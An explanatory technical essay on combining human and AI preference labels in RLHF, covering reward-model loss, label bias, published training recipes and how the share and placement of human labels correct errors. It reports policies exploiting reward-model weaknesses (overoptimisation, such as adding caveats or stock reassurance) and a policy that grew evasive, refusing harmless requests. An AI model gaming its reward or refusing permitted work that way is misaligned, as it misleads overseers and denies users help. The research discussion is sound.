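# Mixing Human and AI Preference Labels: How the Ratio and Placement Affect Reward Model Errors

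## How preference labels become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these choices so that it can score responses nobody has looked at. Then they train the language model to write responses that score well. Since about 2022, developers have also had language models make the comparisons, a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

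The main attraction of AI preference labels is their price. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Anyone with a fixed budget must therefore decide how many labels should come from people and which comparisons those people should see. Both choices depend on how a label affects training, which is easiest to see by following a single comparison through that process.

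### One comparison, from label to policy

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

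The preference label records only the prompt, the two responses, and which one the annotator preferred, not the reason for the choice. The annotator may have chosen GPT-4's answer because they knew that Zuma had left office in 2018, or because the answer is longer, more polite or more cautious. The label fits all of these explanations equally well, and only labels on other pairs can separate them.

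Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number, the score r. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here that number is the difference between the two scores, so equal scores give 0.5, and adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to another score.

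Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices more probable. The cross-entropy loss for each label is −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the winning response and r_l is the score of the losing one. Suppose that early in training the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had clicked the wrong button, the same scores would give a loss of 1.31. If the gap widens to 3, the predicted probability rises to 0.95, and the loss is 0.05 for the correct label and 3.05 for the mistaken one. Because a wrong label produces the largest loss where the model is most confident, a few wrong labels are enough to keep the scores closer together.

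Over many labels on similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the fraction of labels that went that way. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer the Ramaphosa answer, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two rewards is about 1. The predicted probabilities can therefore be compared with how often people actually prefer the response, and a reward model is calibrated if the two match. Among all the pairs to which a calibrated model gives 73%, people prefer the response it favors about 73% of the time.

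In the last step the reward model takes the annotator's place. The policy (the language model under training) writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

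where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved and τ sets the price of moving. As Liu and colleagues explain, without the penalty the policy may drift into exploiting weaknesses of the reward model. Imagine that the reward model has picked up a general liking for caveats from labels like the one above. The policy can then collect reward by telling users to check the latest sources after every answer, including sums.

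Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) named this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels to measure it would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those models. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward, rose and then fell. Overoptimisation is training past that peak. They also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, which is one reason to want many cheap labels.

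Several of the experiments on mixed labels skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their starting point is that the penalised objective above has an exact solution: the best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where β is the same penalty weight as τ. Turn this around, and the reward of a response equals β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, since only differences count. So the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the scores, and the loss becomes

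−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and y_w and y_l the winning and losing responses. In the example, training makes the Ramaphosa answer more likely than it was under the reference model, relative to the Zuma answer. The labels enter through the same formula as before, so DPO is a reasonable cheap stand-in for studying what bad labels do. It is a weaker stand-in for studying overoptimisation, because standard DPO works on a fixed set of responses and the policy never goes looking for new ones that score well.

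### How a language model produces a label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical AI labelling procedure. The prompt begins with instructions, sometimes followed by a few worked examples, then gives the text and two candidate responses, and ends with "Preferred Response=". The researchers take the probabilities that the labeller assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to sum to one. Language models, especially small ones, tend to favour the response in a particular position, so the researchers run the prompt again with the responses in reverse order and average the results.

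Say the AI labeller gives the Ramaphosa answer 0.9 when it comes first and 0.7 when it comes second. The average, 0.8, is a soft label. Rounding it up to 1 gives a hard label, as does a single human click. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling no matter how large the gap between the scores grows. With a soft label of 0.8, the loss is −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8, a gap of about 1.4. Soft labels therefore train the reward model to match the AI labeller's confidence, which helps only if that confidence is warranted.

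*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the labeller answered directly. When the labeller reasoned step by step first, it usually committed to one option in its reasoning, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Restricting those probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better than leaving them unchanged. The problem remains, since Lambert describes reasoning before choosing as the more common practice now.

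A labeller asked only to pick the better response has to decide what "better" means. A constitution defines it in a list of written principles. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 and drew one at random for each comparison; one principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". People still set the standard, but they do it in a page of text instead of tens of thousands of labels, and they can revise it without paying for new ones. The text doesn't ensure that the labeller applies it correctly. A model that tends to mistake length for wisdom will still favour longer responses.

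### Share and placement

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) models a dataset with n human-labelled pairs and a larger number, N, of AI-labelled pairs, where the AI labeller's preference probabilities may differ from people's. The human share is n / (n + N). Placement is the rule that decides which pairs get human labels.

Two datasets with the same share of human labels can have very different numbers of wrong labels. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs and the budget covers human labels for 100 of them, a 10% share. In 200 of the pairs the longer response is worse, and the AI labeller picks it every time. The AI labeller is right on the other 800. Assume for simplicity that the human labels are always right. If the human labels go to random pairs, about 20 of them replace wrong AI labels, and about 180 wrong labels remain. If they all go to pairs the AI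 labeller gets wrong, 100 remain. If they all go to pairs it already gets right, all 200 remain.

Nobody knows in advance which 200 pairs are bad. A placement rule has to rely on signs of a bad label, such as a labeller probability close to 0.5, and these signs are absent when the labeller is confidently wrong.

Wrong labels damage a reward model in three ways. They can make it poorly calibrated. They can pass on the AI labeller's biases, so that the reward model gives more credit to a feature such as length than people would. They can also create exploitable errors, where a kind of response that people dislike earns a high score and the policy can learn to produce it. These problems overlap, but they don't always occur together. A reward model can put every pair in the right order and still be far too confident. A bias towards length can go undetected on test pairs of similar length and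 become exploitable once the policy can produce longer responses.

### How far people agree

All of this treats people's choices as the target, but people often disagree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared research reports, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. The choices were hard because the researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question.

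Annotators don't seem to disagree because they rush. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work tasks, people from the relevant occupation spent over an hour on average comparing pieces of work, and they agreed 71% of the time. Agreement varies widely with the material. Annotators for *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, reached nearly 80% agreement on a sample of 300 prompts. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) found 56.0% agreement, not much better than chance, on which of two arguments is more persuasive.

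People also sometimes contradict their own earlier preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers to their own questions after three days. They picked the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called their choice much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but differences in taste between people can't explain the changed choices.

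A reward model scored against a majority vote can score higher than the rate at which two annotators agree, because a majority is more consistent than one person. Lv and colleagues call their 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, but this looks too low, since they score models against the majority of three experts. If each expert independently picked the consensus answer 83% of the time, two experts would agree on about 71% of pairs, but a model that always picked the consensus answer would match the majority on 92%. Something similar happened in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where an AI judge matched the human majority 72.0% of the time although two humans agreed only 56.0% of the time.

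The arithmetic only works if a consensus exists. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from both human and AI labels, concluded that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal even when annotators follow a structured protocol. When the project relabelled its human-verified data by several methods, AI labelling with human guidance matched the verified labels better than purely human annotation did. So a human label isn't automatically the most trustworthy one available, and the trusted labels used to correct others are the ones somebody has chosen to treat as the standard.

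### Noisy humans, biased AI?

Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human data is high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic preference data is low-noise and high-bias. Noise here means random label errors whose direction is unrelated to the content of the responses. Bias means consistently favoring some feature more than the people whose preferences count do. Random errors average out as labels accumulate, but bias doesn't, so if the rule holds, it would make sense to collect many AI labels and enough human labels to measure the AI labels' bias. But the rule still needs to be tested, and both halves of it have problems.

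*TaP* found that AI labellers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human figure. Agreement would be high whether the labellers were all right or all had the same bias. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has a clear case of bias: automatic judges were substantially more likely than the users themselves to choose answers that drew on the users' stored personal information. An AI labeller can also contradict itself on a single pair, as shown by the position effect that Lee and colleagues had to average away.

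The assumption that errors in human labels are random looks shakier. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who gave conflicting ratings to the same or similar material. Some of the inconsistency they found is noise. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so their errors lean towards "harmless" and are not random. Leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

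The rating scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The annotators also rated single prompts rather than choosing between two responses, so extending the result to preference labels is a guess. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting such annotators would make a better reward model.

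## Where the labels come from in published training recipes

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic created the first large mixture of human and AI labels in 2022. They trained their reward model on 135,296 helpfulness comparisons by crowdworkers and 182,831 harmlessness comparisons by a language model, so people made about 43% of the labels.

The 43% human share combines 100% for helpfulness with zero for harmlessness. The subject of a prompt determined whether humans or the AI labelled it, so this is a case of placement as much as of ratio. In a footnote, Bai and colleagues write that they could have mixed both kinds of label within each subject, but kept human labels out of harmlessness to demonstrate their technique. They didn't claim that this was the best split. Because no harmlessness pair in the mixture had a human label, nobody could use the training data to measure how often the AI labeller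 disagreed with people about harm.

### How Anthropic made its harmlessness labels

People wrote 42,496 of the harmlessness prompts while trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. A language model generated the other 140,335 from examples. The researchers fine-tuned a model on less harmful rewrites of earlier answers, then used it to produce two responses to each prompt. The AI labeller compared the two responses under one principle from the constitution, and its probabilities became a soft label.

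In a second version, the labeller reasoned step by step before choosing. The researchers switched to a model already trained with RLHF for helpfulness, because it wrote better reasoning. So even the harmlessness labels in this version depended partly on human labels, which had helped train the labeller.

The reasoning also pushed the labeller's probabilities towards 0 or 1, and a policy trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, so a label of 0.99 becomes 0.6. Wider limits of 0.2 and 0.8 had improved the results only slightly.

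The Bradley-Terry formula explains why this could happen. The loss for a label with target probability p is lowest when the score gap between the two responses is log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 4.6 for a label of 0.99 and 0.4 for a label of 0.6. The clamped label still favours the same response, but its target gap is less than a tenth as large, so exaggerating whatever the labeller likes raises the policy's reward much less.

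Clamping makes the reward model less well calibrated. Suppose people would agree with the labeller on 95% of some group of pairs. A reward model that fits the clamped labels will give the labeller's choices in those pairs a probability of about 60%, which is far too low. This deliberate miscalibration seems to have produced a better policy, but the evidence is thin. Bai and colleagues list clamping among several strategies that helped "qualitatively", and they report no measurement of its effect.

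Clamping also changes how much each label counts. A label's effect on the score gap is proportional to the difference between its target and the reward model's current prediction. A reward model that has learned nothing predicts 0.5 for every pair, so a human choice, with a target of 1, has an effect of 0.5, while an AI label clamped to 0.6 has an effect of 0.1. If nearly all of the 182,831 AI labels hit the clamp, together they start out with about as much influence as 37,000 human labels. The human labels would then have about 79% of the influence at the start of training, although they make up only 43% of the labels. This balance shifts as the model's predictions change.

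Bai and colleagues plotted the calibration of their AI labels. They took pairs of responses that they had written or ranked themselves, and compared the labeller's probabilities with how often it picked the better response. The labels made without step-by-step reasoning were reasonably well calibrated, which the researchers suspect is why soft labels beat hard ones. But the researchers, not crowdworkers or users, had decided which responses were better. The plot also covers only the labeller, and a reward model trained on calibrated labels can still be miscalibrated on responses unlike those in its training data. Citing their earlier work, Bai and colleagues warn that reward model scores become less calibrated at higher values, and training pushes the policy towards those values.

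### Errors on both sides

When the researchers trained the policy too long, its responses became too harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or most of its responses included stock reassurance. One response to a question about whether white people are superior to other races rejected the idea and explained why, then ended with "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues identify this as the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues had described.

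The reassurance could have come from the labeller's own taste or from principles that favour a friendly person's answer, or the reward model could have picked it up by accident. Bai and colleagues didn't separate these explanations. They rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive responses, which seemed to help. They also found that drawing on all 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using a single principle for every label.

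The human harmlessness labels from Anthropic's earlier work had a different fault. Crowdworkers had chosen the more harmless response, and a refusal such as "I can't answer that" is harmless, so the policy trained on those labels became evasive. This systematic bias probably came from the instructions rather than from careless labeling.

In Bai and colleagues' best-known result, crowdworkers judged the policy trained on AI harmlessness labels to be less harmful than the one trained on human labels. Other differences could have affected this comparison. Bai and colleagues told the judges to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one, an instruction they introduced after collecting the human training labels. Those labels also came mostly from workers on Upwork and Mechanical Turk, while the judges worked for Surge AI. And only the policy with AI labels started from a model fine-tuned on less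 harmful rewrites of model responses. The result is good evidence that the new method worked, but much weaker evidence that an AI labels harm better than people with the same instructions.

### What later developers disclose

Lambert writes in his textbook that synthetic preference data performs about as well as human data in academic work, but that frontier labs still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". A company that thinks this way has little reason to publish its label counts. The recipes discussed here are all for open-weight models, and even their developers vary a lot in how much they explain.

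*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. Its helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses, all labelled by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, with no human labels. DeepSeek-V3 compared the two responses with its own answer and gave one of five verdicts, ranging from a tie to "significantly better" for either response. It judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses randomised. The researchers averaged the four scores and kept the pair only if the difference was greater than 1. They also kept the lengths of winning and losing responses comparable across the dataset.

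These steps only partly address known weaknesses of AI labellers. Balancing the lengths keeps the reward model from learning that longer responses usually win, but it doesn't correct the pairs in which DeepSeek-V3 chose the worse response because it was longer. Dropping the close pairs removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes the examples from which a reward model could learn that two responses are about equally good.

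For safety, DeepSeek trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. The dataset's description doesn't identify who marked them, so people could have supplied anywhere from none to 62% of the labels across the two datasets. The format is also unclear, because the main text describes labels on single responses, whereas the appendix describes both datasets as ranked responses.

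DeepSeek used human annotators, but their best-documented work was on demonstrations. They rewrote some of the model's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model imitated their rewrites, and people then checked its output. A human share computed from preference labels does not count this work.

NVIDIA's Nemotron models show how published recipes can become less detailed over successive releases. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the RLHF data of an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Nano, and lists three sources: HelpSteer3, a dataset that NVIDIA collected from human annotators; a subset of arena-human-preference-140k, which contains votes by visitors to a public chatbot comparison site; and a "synthetic safety blend". As at Anthropic, people cover general quality and synthetic data covers safety. But "synthetic" could mean that a model wrote the prompts, wrote the responses or chose the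 preferred responses, and only in the last case would the labels be AI labels.

The generative reward model in this recipe writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them, rather than producing a single number. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA enlarged both the reward model and its training data after finding that more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially a small one. The account of this change omits how many labels were added and whether they came from people or a model.

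The most recent of these releases is *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October. NVIDIA used RLHF to train an "alignment teacher", a specialist model for conversation. The training blend resembled the one for Ultra, with "newly collected preference data" added. The section again omits the number of labels and who or what produced them. The preference labels also affect the finished model less directly than in older recipes. They train a reward model, which is used to train the alignment teacher, one of several specialists that the final model learns to imitate. The alignment teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first round of this imitation and 30% in the second.

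A developer can also create preference labels without having a human or an AI judge the responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a DPO dataset built by "delta learning", which is based on the idea that the gap in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is. The developers therefore paired responses with deliberately worse ones. Because this pairing determines which response is labeled as preferred, the label comes from neither a human nor an AI judge. A ratio of human to AI labels would be misleading for this dataset even with complete disclosure.

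| Recipe | Preference data | Who chose the winner | Gaps in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness | 135,296 comparisons | Crowdworkers | None on source or count |
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness | 182,831 comparisons | A language model | None on source or count |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, helpfulness | 66,000 pairs | DeepSeek-V3 | Number of discarded pairs |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, safety | 106,000 prompts with "safe" or "unsafe" labels | Not stated | Labeller |
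| *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, reusing Nemotron 3 Nano data | HelpSteer3, arena votes and a synthetic safety blend | People for the first two | Counts; what "synthetic" covers |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | More reward model data than before | Not stated with the reward model | Labeller and count |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Earlier blend plus new preference data | Not stated with the alignment teacher | Labeller and count |
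| *Olmo 3*, reasoning model | Responses paired with worse ones | Set by construction | Doesn't fit a human-AI ratio |

A gap in the table means that the passage describing that reward model or dataset gives no count. The count may appear elsewhere in a long technical report or in the released data. For *Tulu 3* (2024), for example, the Allen Institute published datasets and code as well as models. Published data is better than a sentence about sources because anyone can count the examples and relabel a sample.

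Developers disagree about where human labels are most needed. Anthropic used its human labels for helpfulness, while DeepSeek used none there. AI labellers are not always a substitute for scarce human ones, since Skywork-Reward-V2's developers deliberately combined the two.

### When the human label comes from a chatbot

A developer can unknowingly misreport the human share, because annotators may ask a chatbot for the answer. The best recent measurement of such chatbot use comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. Earlier estimates relied on workers' admissions or on unreliable detectors. Sehgal and colleagues instead obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who worked on Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and matched them by time with 712,930 submissions between December 2022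 and February 2026. They then used a classifier to determine whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer that the participant was meant to provide.

The researchers found 7,100 assisted submissions, or 1.00% of the total. About 68% of the workers had made at least one, but most did so rarely. The 21 workers with the most assisted submissions accounted for 64% of them, and excluding those workers lowers the rate to 0.40%. The researchers found no increase over the three years.

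About 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. Preference labels that record a choice between two responses are also fixed-format answers, so they leave no text for a detector to examine. Prolific's own detector covers only open-ended questions. Payment decisions didn't discourage AI use either, since researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that broke a visible ban on AI and had a payment decision.

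The 1% figure could be too high or too low for reward model annotators. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the figure, but three quarters also used other AI services whose histories the researchers didn't collect, which lowers it. AI assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks. Comparing long chatbot answers carefully often takes a while and pays well, so I expect a labelling project to have more AI assistance than the average Prolific study, though the researchers didn't measure this.

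How often annotators use AI also depends heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a series of surveys with 250 participants in total and found that the share of answers written with a language model's help ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data. The sample is small and the task was answering surveys, so 80% is not an estimate for preference labelling. Still, the difference between platforms makes a label count hard to interpret if the developer doesn't say where the annotators came from. Anthropic's use of Mechanical Turk is less of a worry because it collected those labels before ChatGPT came out.

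When annotators pass pairs to a chatbot, the human share of a mixture falls below its nominal value. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, of which 40,000 are nominally human. If annotators passed 1% of their pairs to a chatbot, people judged 39,600, and the human share is 39.6%. If they passed on 80%, people judged 8,000, and the share is 8%.

Contamination does more damage if the developer uses the human labels to measure the AI labeller's bias. Suppose the labeller disagrees with people on 25% of pairs, and the annotators' chatbot makes the same choices as the labeller. If 1% of the human labels are contaminated, the measured disagreement is 24.75%, which is close to the true figure. If 80% are contaminated, it falls to 5%, and a badly biased labeller seems to agree closely with people. Contamination is easier to remove when it is concentrated in a few workers, but it can also make the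 labels for one subject useless if those workers judged most of its pairs.

An annotator can use an AI tool and still make their own judgment. For the question about the South African president, one annotator might ask a chatbot who holds the office, then decide which answer is better. Another might paste in both answers and copy the chatbot's verdict. Both labels count as human under the usual definition, because a person made the final choice. Sehgal and colleagues' classifier distinguished between help that supplied the substance of an answer and help with instructions or wording, and a labelling protocol could do the same. If the protocol allows AI tools, the developer would need to record what annotators asked and whether they had already made a choice, to help distinguish independent judgments from copied verdicts.

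### What a recipe can establish

A published recipe is good evidence that a method is workable. Constitutional AI showed that a reward model does not need human labels on every subject. DeepSeek-R1 showed that training could produce a strong model even when an AI labeller made every helpfulness comparison. In that recipe, however, Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

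In the final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, its score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the AI preference labels. The same stage included more training on reasoning, with rewards from fixed rules. The benchmark also uses GPT-4 as its judge, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce its labels, so some of the gain may come from learning what an AI judge likes under that prompt. People might like the new answers just as much, but we can't tell from this score.

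Developers also adjust the reward after the reward model has scored a response. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA added a bonus for responses shorter than others to the same prompt, and a further one for the shortest response if its quality was high enough. Verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy. The aim was to cut redundant reasoning, but a bonus like this would also offset a labeller's preference for long answers. Someone who looked only at the finished model could then wrongly conclude that the labels had no length bias.

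A reward model can also affect the policy before reinforcement learning starts. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's conversation data, NVIDIA generated several candidate answers to each prompt and used an existing reward model to select the one to train on. Any bias in that reward model's labels could enter the policy at this point, and again when a reward model scored the policy during reinforcement learning.

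Isolating the effect of the labels would require two training runs that differed only in their labellers, with the same prompts, responses, starting model and amount of optimisation. Anthropic's comparison of human and AI harmlessness labels came closest, but it also changed the starting model and the definition of a good answer.

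## What a reward model learns from two kinds of labeller

Imagine a group of pairs so alike that the reward model gives the first response the same probability p of winning in every one. People choose the first response with probability pH, and the AI labeller chooses it with probability pAI. If a fraction a of the labels is human and the rest come from the AI, the fraction of all labels that favour the first response is

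q = a·pH + (1 − a)·pAI

The average loss is lowest when p equals this fraction, q, because its slope, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only there. Training therefore pushes the reward model towards p = a·pH + (1 − a)·pAI, the average of the two labellers' probabilities weighted by their shares of the labels, and pushes the reward gap towards the log-odds of p, log(p / (1 − p)). The loss does not depend on who supplied a label, so the AI labeller's influence grows with the number of labels it produces, however reliable they are.

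Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same algebra for a mixture of ordinary annotators and annotators under sustained stress. If the mixture moves a preference from 0.50 to 0.53, the reward gap changes by only about 0.12, but the ideal policy multiplies the odds between the two responses by exp(0.12/τ), where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. With τ = 0.1, the odds shift by a factor of 3.3 towards the favoured response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements of stressed annotators, and their numbers are illustrative, but the algebra applies to any kind of labeller.

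### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose people prefer the first response 80% of the time, and a labeller with the same preferences reverses 20% of its labels at random. The first response then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the labels. The reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but the first response still scores higher. In general, a flip rate of ε turns a preference probability p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p. This multiplies the difference between p and 0.5 by 1 − 2ε, so the preference reverses only if more than half the labels flip.

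If this labeller is the AI and the human labels are clean, the mixture always lies between 0.68 and 0.80. Raising the human share makes the reward model more confident and better calibrated to people's preferences, but never changes how it ranks the responses.

For some purposes, a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model ranks all responses as the true reward does, optimising against it produces a policy with a higher average true reward than the reference model. The proof assumes that the reference model can produce every response and that some responses are better than others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will be the best available. With the same KL penalty, a reward gap of 0.75 pushes the policy towards the better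 response about half as hard as a gap of 1.39.

Random errors also make the order harder to learn from a limited number of labels. Telling 0.68 from 0.50 takes roughly 2.8 times as many labels as telling 0.80 from 0.50, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion for neural reward models. It bounds the true reward lost by always choosing the response with the highest estimated score. Without any assumption about how clear the preferences are, the bound grows with the cube root of the model's squared error; as preferences become clearer, it approaches the squared error itself. For a squared error of 0.01, the bound falls from about 0.22 towards 0.01, ignoring constants. These are upper limits, so actual losses could be much smaller in both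 cases. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), random swaps reduced the model's confidence, measured by its reward margins, well before they had much effect on accuracy.

### Systematic bias can reverse the order

Nishimori and colleagues motivate their work partly with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's. Their theorem requires error rates below one half, but this annotator is wrong whenever GPT-3.5's response is better. On those pairs, the errors all favour GPT-4's response, and the reward model can rank the two responses in the wrong order.

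Take pairs in which the longer response is padded and worse. People choose it 30% of the time, and an AI labeller that likes length chooses it 90% of the time. The mixture formula gives p = 0.9 − 0.6a for the longer response:

| Human share on these pairs | Learned probability for the longer response | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
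| 67% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.42 | −0.32 |
| 100% | 0.30 | −0.85 |

The reward model wrongly ranks the longer response higher until humans label more than two thirds of these pairs. Even when they label 80%, it gives the longer response a 42% chance of being preferred, while people choose it only 30% of the time.

In general, the human share must exceed (pAI − 0.5) / (pAI − pH) to correct the order. This threshold is highest when the AI labeller is confident and people are nearly evenly divided. If people chose the longer response 45% of the time instead of 30%, it would rise to 89%. Less confident AI labels lower the threshold. If the developers clamped the labels to 0.6, as Bai and colleagues did, the threshold in the original example would fall to one third, but the clamp would also weaken the labels that the AI gets right.

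Collecting more labels in the same proportions does not change the result, because the formula depends on the human share, not the number of labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this problem from the correlated errors that labellers make when they share conditions. In their illustration, 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Repeated verdicts from one AI labeller are probably much more correlated than that.

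### The same human labels in different places

Suppose these biased pairs make up 10% of the data, and the budget covers human labels for 7% of all pairs. If the developers assign the human labels at random, 7% of the biased pairs get one. For the biased pairs, the learned probability that the worse response is preferred is then 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.07 ≈ 0.86, which gives the worse response a reward 1.80 higher than the better one. If the developers assign every human label to the biased pairs, 70% of those pairs get one, and the probability falls to 0.48, so the better response gets a slightly higher reward.

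With random placement, reaching the two-thirds threshold would take human labels on two thirds of the whole dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is about 66,700 human labels instead of 6,700.

The saving depends on finding the biased pairs. If a detector flags 20% of the data, including all the biased pairs, and the developers spread the same budget evenly over the flagged pairs, the human share falls to 35% and the learned probability is 0.69, so the order is wrong again. Also, no human checks the unflagged pairs, as with the harmlessness pairs in Anthropic's mixture.

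### Counting human labels more than once

Developers can also multiply the loss on each human label by a weight w. The effective human share becomes

w·a / (w·a + 1 − a)

If 6% of the labels are human and each counts four times, the effective human share is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.94), or about 20%. This lowers the learned probability for the padded responses from 0.86 to 0.78. Raising the effective human share to two thirds by weighting alone would require counting each human label more than 31 times.

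Giving human labels a large weight makes the result depend on very few people. If 60 of 1,000 labels are human and each counts 4 times as much as an AI label, the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample gives about 730 equally weighted labels. At weight 31, it gives about 130. One careless human label then has as much influence as 31 AI labels, including on pairs where the AI labeller was right.

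Weighting works better when combined with placement. If humans label 3% of all pairs, all within the biased 10%, the human share there is 30%. Giving each human label a weight of five raises the effective share to 68%, which is just enough to correct the order.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding near-copies of a response can change the rewards that standard training assigns. The paper proposes giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In a case study that used language models to annotate answers to one prompt, near-copies affected the standard rewards significantly more than the reweighted ones. Synthetic data with many variations on the same answer could therefore have more influence than its label count suggests.

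### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation treats each group of similar pairs separately and assumes that the reward model can fit every group's probability. The Bradley-Terry model may not allow this, even if each labeller follows it perfectly. Suppose people score response A two points higher than B and score B and C equally, while the AI scores A and B equally and B two points higher than C. In an equal mixture of their labels, A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 88% of the time. Scores that fit the first two figures predict 83% for the third, so no set of scores fits all three.

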